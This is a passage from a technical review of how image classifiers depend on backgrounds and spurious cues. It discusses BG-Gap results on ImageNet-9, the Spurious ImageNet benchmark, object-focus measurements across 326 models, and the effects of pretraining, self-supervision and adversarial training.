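Xiao and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that are almost equally accurate on ORIGINAL. The one trained on IN-9L has a BG-Gap of 14.3 points and a background-only accuracy of 43.6%, against 6.0 points and 17.8% for the one trained on all of ImageNet. The pattern is the same but weaker for WRN-50x2. Since the architecture is the same within each pair, the difference must come from the training images, the labels or the way the networks were trained.

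The difference in background-only accuracy may come mostly from the networks' different label sets. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time for an IN-9L network but only 4.1% for an ImageNet network, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lie outside the nine groups. Both ResNet-50s score about four times their chance level.

This explanation works less well for the BG-Gap, because answers outside the nine groups count as errors on both MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND. These errors could still lower accuracy more on one than on the other. Recalculating the gap with the ImageNet network restricted to the 370 relevant classes would show how much they affect it.

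Xiao and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that finer labels make a network rely more on the object, because related objects, such as beetles on similar leaves, are hard to tell apart by background. They trained networks on the same photographs with between nine and 144 labels. With 144 labels, the BG-Gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine, and accuracy on ORIGINAL was lower. The reduction in BG-Gap is about two standard errors if we treat the test sets as separate samples, so finer labels may help a little. It is roughly a quarter of the difference in BG-Gap between the nine-label network and the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

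The second explanation was the number of training photographs. When Xiao and colleagues increased it, accuracy rose on all the test sets but the BG-Gap hardly changed. In log-odds, however, a 15-point gap is 0.65 between 55% and 70% accuracy and 1.10 between 75% and 90%. If the gap stays constant as accuracy rises through this range, the network is benefiting more from a matching background.

The results are also not entirely consistent, since the IN-9L network, trained on four times as many photographs as the ORIGINAL network, did have a clearly smaller gap. The experiment on dataset size used a lower learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), which may partly explain the inconsistency. In both sets of results, more photographs of the same nine groups still leave the gap above 6 points.

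Xiao and colleagues suggested that training on photographs of other classes might reduce reliance on backgrounds. This seems plausible. Leaves in IN-9L mostly appear with insects and a few other kinds of animal, but in ImageNet they also appear with fruit, vegetables and flowerpots, so a leaf is weaker evidence for "insect". Neither experiment tests this, because finer labels divide the objects without changing the scenes. The ImageNet network was also trained on more photographs from the nine groups themselves, including several times as many dogs, because IN-9L keeps the groups equal in size.

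### Giving the background its own label

A larger list of classes can help more directly if the new classes include the misleading cue. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "hummingbird" but not "bird feeder". ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000 classes, has both, so training on it rewards a network for telling them apart.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested whether this kind of pretraining helps. They first had to find cues that a classifier had wrongly attached to a class. Let φ(x) be the features of image x that reach the last layer, w the weights for the class, and ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x) the list of separate contributions to the class's score. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a principal component analysis of ψ over the class's training images, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the contributions vary most. The score can then be rewritten as

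score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − mean of ψ))

Each α is the part of the score that comes from one pattern of variation. For hummingbirds, one of these patterns was bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of the training photographs.

For each class, a person looked at ten components, each shown with the training images that activated it most and an image generated to maximize it. After a second person checked the choices, 322 misleading features remained, spread over 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 real photographs for each of 100 of these features. The photographs show the feature but not the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird or graffiti with no freight car.

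Their measure compares these photographs with ordinary validation images of the same class. For hummingbirds, it is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a randomly chosen image of a real hummingbird than to a randomly chosen image of a feeder. The mean AUC (area under the curve) is the average of this value over the 100 classes. A classifier that always gives the real object the higher probability scores 1, and one that can't tell the two apart scores 0.5.

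More accurate classifiers generally did better. Among 23 ordinary classifiers trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rank correlation between accuracy and mean AUC, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.54. This relationship is weaker than the one Li found for the hardest pairing. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% accuracy scored 0.851, the same as an EfficientNetV2-L with 85.7%, while a ResNet-101 with 82.8% scored 0.748.

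The table compares networks of the same architecture with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. "1k" is the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The last column gives the score before fine-tuning, where Neuhaus and colleagues reported it.

| Network | 1k only: accuracy (%) | 1k only: mean AUC | 21k, then 1k: accuracy (%) | 21k, then 1k: mean AUC | 21k only: mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.2 | 0.846 | 86.0 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
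| EfficientNetV2-L | 85.7 | 0.851 | 86.8 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 | 0.802 | 86.3 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 0.803 | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 0.850 | 86.0 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-S | 81.4 | 0.851 | 83.1 | 0.845 | – |
| DeiT3-L | 85.8 | 0.863 | 87.7 | 0.895 | – |

Pretraining improved the score of every network here except DeiT3-S. It also raised accuracy, but the higher accuracy does not explain the whole improvement. The pretrained EfficientNetV2-M has 86.0% accuracy and a mean AUC of 0.892, while ConvNeXtV2-L, trained on 1k alone, has 86.1% and 0.845.

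Fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes then removed between a sixth and almost half of the gain from pretraining in the five networks with all three scores. This could happen even if the networks forgot nothing about feeders. Before fine-tuning, a network can give most of its probability to "bird feeder". Afterwards that answer is unavailable, so the network must assign the probability to other classes, perhaps "hummingbird". The Swin transformers are an exception in the published table, where Swin-B rose from 0.808 to 0.877 with fine-tuning.

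Model size had no consistent effect. Four EfficientNets trained partly on the 300 million images of Google's JFT collection scored 0.924, 0.875, 0.907 and 0.914, from smallest to largest. Pretraining on still larger datasets, including billions of captioned images, gave scores no better than pretraining on ImageNet-21k. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that data quality mattered more than quantity for CLIP. Labels that separate object from cue may improve data quality in a way that adding more photographs can't.

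Neuhaus and colleagues also reduced the dependence without any training, by removing the positive part of each misleading α from the class score. VOLO-D5, the most accurate of the 1k networks, went from 0.882 to 0.907, and its accuracy stayed at 87.1%. So some of the dependence did not contribute to accuracy on the validation images.

Like background-only accuracy, this measure tests how a network responds to a cue when the object is absent, though many of the cues are objects, not scenes. A network can also score highly and still mislabel many pictures of the cue. A pretrained ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on quills but labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as "quill". Because the measure compares the cue with the real object, a network can improve its score by becoming more confident about hummingbirds while responding to feeders as before. This may be why BEiT models, which named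 the missing object most often in Bersch and colleagues' empty scenes, are among the best on Spurious ImageNet.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong, and they used one of those four to rank the candidates. So the test is probably somewhat harder for those four and closely related classifiers than for others.

### Object focus in 326 models

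The largest comparison uses ImageNet-9. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. One of these they call object focus:

object focus = 1 − (accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND)

Object focus is one minus the BG-Gap, with accuracies written as fractions, so an object focus of 0.93 means a gap of 7 points. It isn't quite the fraction of decisions based on the foreground, which is how Hesse and colleagues describe it, because a classifier that guessed at random would be equally accurate on both sets and score a perfect 1.

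Across all 326 models, object focus has a rank correlation of 0.72 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.48 with the number of parameters. Xiao and colleagues' original observation therefore holds in a much larger and newer collection. Accuracy and size are also correlated with each other, at 0.31. The partial correlations, which control for the other variable, are about 0.68 for accuracy and 0.39 for size. Larger models therefore tend to have smaller gaps even at a given accuracy, though parameter counts are a rough guide because those of the image-text models include the text network. Hesse and colleagues also report that size is more strongly associated with the other desirable properties in transformers than in convolutional networks. In Bersch and colleagues' test, greater size helped from a small to a base ViT but not from base to large.

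To study particular training choices, Hesse and colleagues matched groups of models as closely as the available networks allowed. The table gives group averages, and its last column shows whether the p-value from a t-test on object focus fell below their thresholds.

| Comparison (models per group) | Accuracy | Object focus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: ImageNet → ImageNet-21k (14) | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 | above 0.2 |
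| Transformers: ImageNet → ImageNet-21k (16) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.95 | above 0.2 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, whole network fine-tuned (25) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 | below 0.05 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, only last layer trained (13) | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.88 | below 0.1 |
| Supervised → semi-supervised (13) | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.93 | above 0.2 |
| Supervised → image-text (24) | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.93 | above 0.2 |
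| Convolutional networks → transformers (46) | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.93 | below 0.05 |
| Standard → adversarial training (11) | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.93 | above 0.2 |

Most of the differences are 1 or 2 points, and because scores are rounded to two decimals, an apparent difference of 1 point could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2. The groups also contain fewer independent comparisons than their sizes suggest, because self-supervised networks with the same architecture are compared with the same supervised network. When only the last layer was trained, two supervised networks were the baselines for eight of the 13 comparisons.

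Better object recognition could also explain changes of this size. If the background evidence stayed the same, a gap of 7 points at 80% accuracy on MIXED-RAND would shrink to 5 points at 86%, which matches the improvement with fine-tuned self-supervised models. Object focus can't be converted to log-odds without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

### Data, architecture and training time

ImageNet-21k pretraining improved scores on Spurious ImageNet considerably, but it raised object focus by only 1 to 2 points, which was not clearly statistically significant. On Spurious ImageNet, a network has to avoid naming an object that isn't there, and having learned "bird feeder" as a separate class should help. In ImageNet-9, the object is in the picture, and the backgrounds are mostly leaves, grass and water, which don't correspond to any single class. Li also found smaller drops on hard backgrounds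 among classifiers with extra training data, but tested only five such classifiers.

The image-text models had the same average object focus as supervised models with the same kind of image network, despite far larger training sets. Their ImageNet accuracy was 7 points lower because Hesse and colleagues tested them without training on ImageNet's labels. Given the overall trend, models with such low accuracy should have had larger gaps, so captions may bring a benefit that doesn't show up in the average. However, some of their extra errors may be confusions between classes in the same one of the nine groups, which ImageNet-9 doesn't count as errors.

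Average accuracy stayed the same only in the comparison of architectures. Hesse and colleagues paired each transformer with a convolutional network whose parameter count differed by less than a million, and found that the transformers' object focus was about 1 point higher. They caution that the pairs may still differ in other ways, such as training method. Neuhaus and colleagues saw no strong advantage for transformers on Spurious ImageNet. If attention helps a network separate an object from its surroundings, the effect on these tests is small.

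Changing the network's basic operations had a larger effect. B-cos networks replace the usual weighted sums with an operation that encourages the weights to align with the input, which makes their decisions easier to explain. Across 12 pairs, B-cos networks had an object focus of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for their standard counterparts, and their accuracy was 2 points lower.

Training time had little effect on object focus. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard networks with versions trained by three modern recipes, which used 100, 300 and 600 passes through the data. Average object focus was 0.92 for the standard networks and 0.91, 0.93 and 0.92 for the three recipes, respectively. The results are also evidence against explaining the general trend mainly by how well models cope with altered pictures. Object focus has a correlation of 0.64 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and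 compression, but the modern recipes reduced measured robustness from 0.50 to 0.06 or less and barely changed object focus.

### Self-supervised models

Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches or by giving similar outputs for different crops of one photograph. To turn them into classifiers, researchers either fine-tune the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs or freeze it and train only a new last layer. In Hesse and colleagues' results, fine-tuning the whole network gave an average gap of about 5 points and training only the last layer gave about 12, compared with 7 for supervised networks.

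The 12-point gap is close to the 11 to 12 points in *LeVLJEPA*, which also added new output layers to frozen networks. Fine-tuning the whole network can change the features themselves as well as how the output layer combines them. Hesse and colleagues found the low object focus surprising, because earlier work had shown that the attention maps of self-supervised transformers follow the outlines of objects. They suggest that attention maps may be poor explanations of what a model uses. The new output layer may also be responsible for the low object focus, as it may be for the gap in *LeVLJEPA*.

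Models within these groups also differ in many other ways. The table lists some models that Hesse and colleagues single out. LVD-142M is a collection of 142 million images. The gap is calculated from the rounded object focus.

| Model | Pretraining data | Training method | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | supervised | 25 | 0.76 | 7 |
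| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | supervised | 86 | 0.81 | 7 |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | ImageNet | self-supervised, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.84 | 5 |
| DINOv2-B | LVD-142M | self-supervised, last layer only | 90 | 0.85 | 6 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | supervised | 87 | 0.86 | 4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | ImageNet-21k | self-supervised, fine-tuned | 88 | 0.87 | 4 |
| EVA02-B/14 | ImageNet-21k | self-supervised, fine-tuned | 87 | 0.88 | 3 |
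| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million image-text pairs | image-text | 427 | 0.76 | 6 |

The two ViT-B/16 models give the most controlled comparison because they have the same architecture, size and training images. One was first trained to reconstruct hidden image patches, a method called masked autoencoding (MAE). Its gap is about 2 points smaller, so self-supervision can accompany a smaller gap even without extra data, although its accuracy is also 3 points higher. Hesse and colleagues think larger pretraining datasets probably explain much of the advantage in the group as a whole.

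Models with only their last layer trained have an average gap of 12 points and an average accuracy of 75%. DINOv2-B, one of these models, does far better, so a frozen network can have a small gap. But DINOv2 differs from most of the group in its data, accuracy and method, so this one result can't show which of them matters.

Model size alone explains little of the variation in the gaps in this table. Six of the eight models have between 86 and 90 million parameters, yet their gaps range from 3 to 7 points. CLIP has nearly five times as many parameters as EVA02-B/14, and its gap is about twice as large.

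### Adversarial training, noise and swaps

In adversarial training, researchers make tiny changes to the training images, chosen to cause errors, and train the network to classify the changed images correctly. Xiao and colleagues found that this did not help reduce the BG-Gap, though it might be expected to make a network give up fragile background cues. In Hesse and colleagues' 11 pairs, average object focus went from 0.94 to 0.93 with adversarial training, no clear change.

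But accuracy fell by 8 points in the same pairs, which alone should have widened the gap. If accuracy on random backgrounds fell from 80% to 72% and the background evidence stayed the same, a gap of 6 points would grow to about 8. The average gap after adversarial training is 7, so background use may have fallen slightly, though rounding alone could explain the difference. Some recent adversarially trained networks do better than the average. A ViT-B with 77% accuracy has an object focus of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the standard ViT-B/16 at 81%.

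Moayeri, Pope and colleagues got a less favourable result in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes* (2022), where they added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. Adversarial training lowered sensitivity to the object relative to the background, and so did contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

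The two kinds of test can disagree because noise weakens a cue, while a swap replaces it. Suppose again that the object contributes f to the log-odds and the background b. If noise on the object removes a share u of its evidence, and noise on the background removes a share v, then the object's part of the total sensitivity is

u × f / (u × f + v × b)

With f = 3, b = 0.6 and both shares at one half, this is 0.83. If training makes object recognition more resistant to noise, so that u falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the result drops to 0.67. The network then appears to rely more on the background, even though b is still 0.6 and the accuracies on MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND have not changed.

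Adversarial training may well have such an effect. In Hesse and colleagues' pairs, it raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture from 0.29 to 0.72 in a test where the two conflict. The outline of a dog survives moderate noise better than the texture of grass does. If networks recognize objects increasingly by shape but still recognize scenes by texture, noise will interfere less with recognizing the object than with recognizing the background. This is only a possible explanation, since none of these studies compared the two tests on the same networks.

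The noise and swap tests may not disagree about contrastive training. Several of the self-supervised networks in Hesse and colleagues' comparison learned by matching different views of a photograph, and the self-supervised group had a clearly larger gap when only the last layer was trained. Whether the two tests agree could therefore depend on how the networks were trained to classify.

Adding noise around the object can reveal a sensitivity to clutter that swapping backgrounds can miss. Some backgrounds are so cluttered that they make an object hard to find without suggesting another class. If these are equally common in MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND, they lower accuracy on both by similar amounts, so the BG-Gap changes little.
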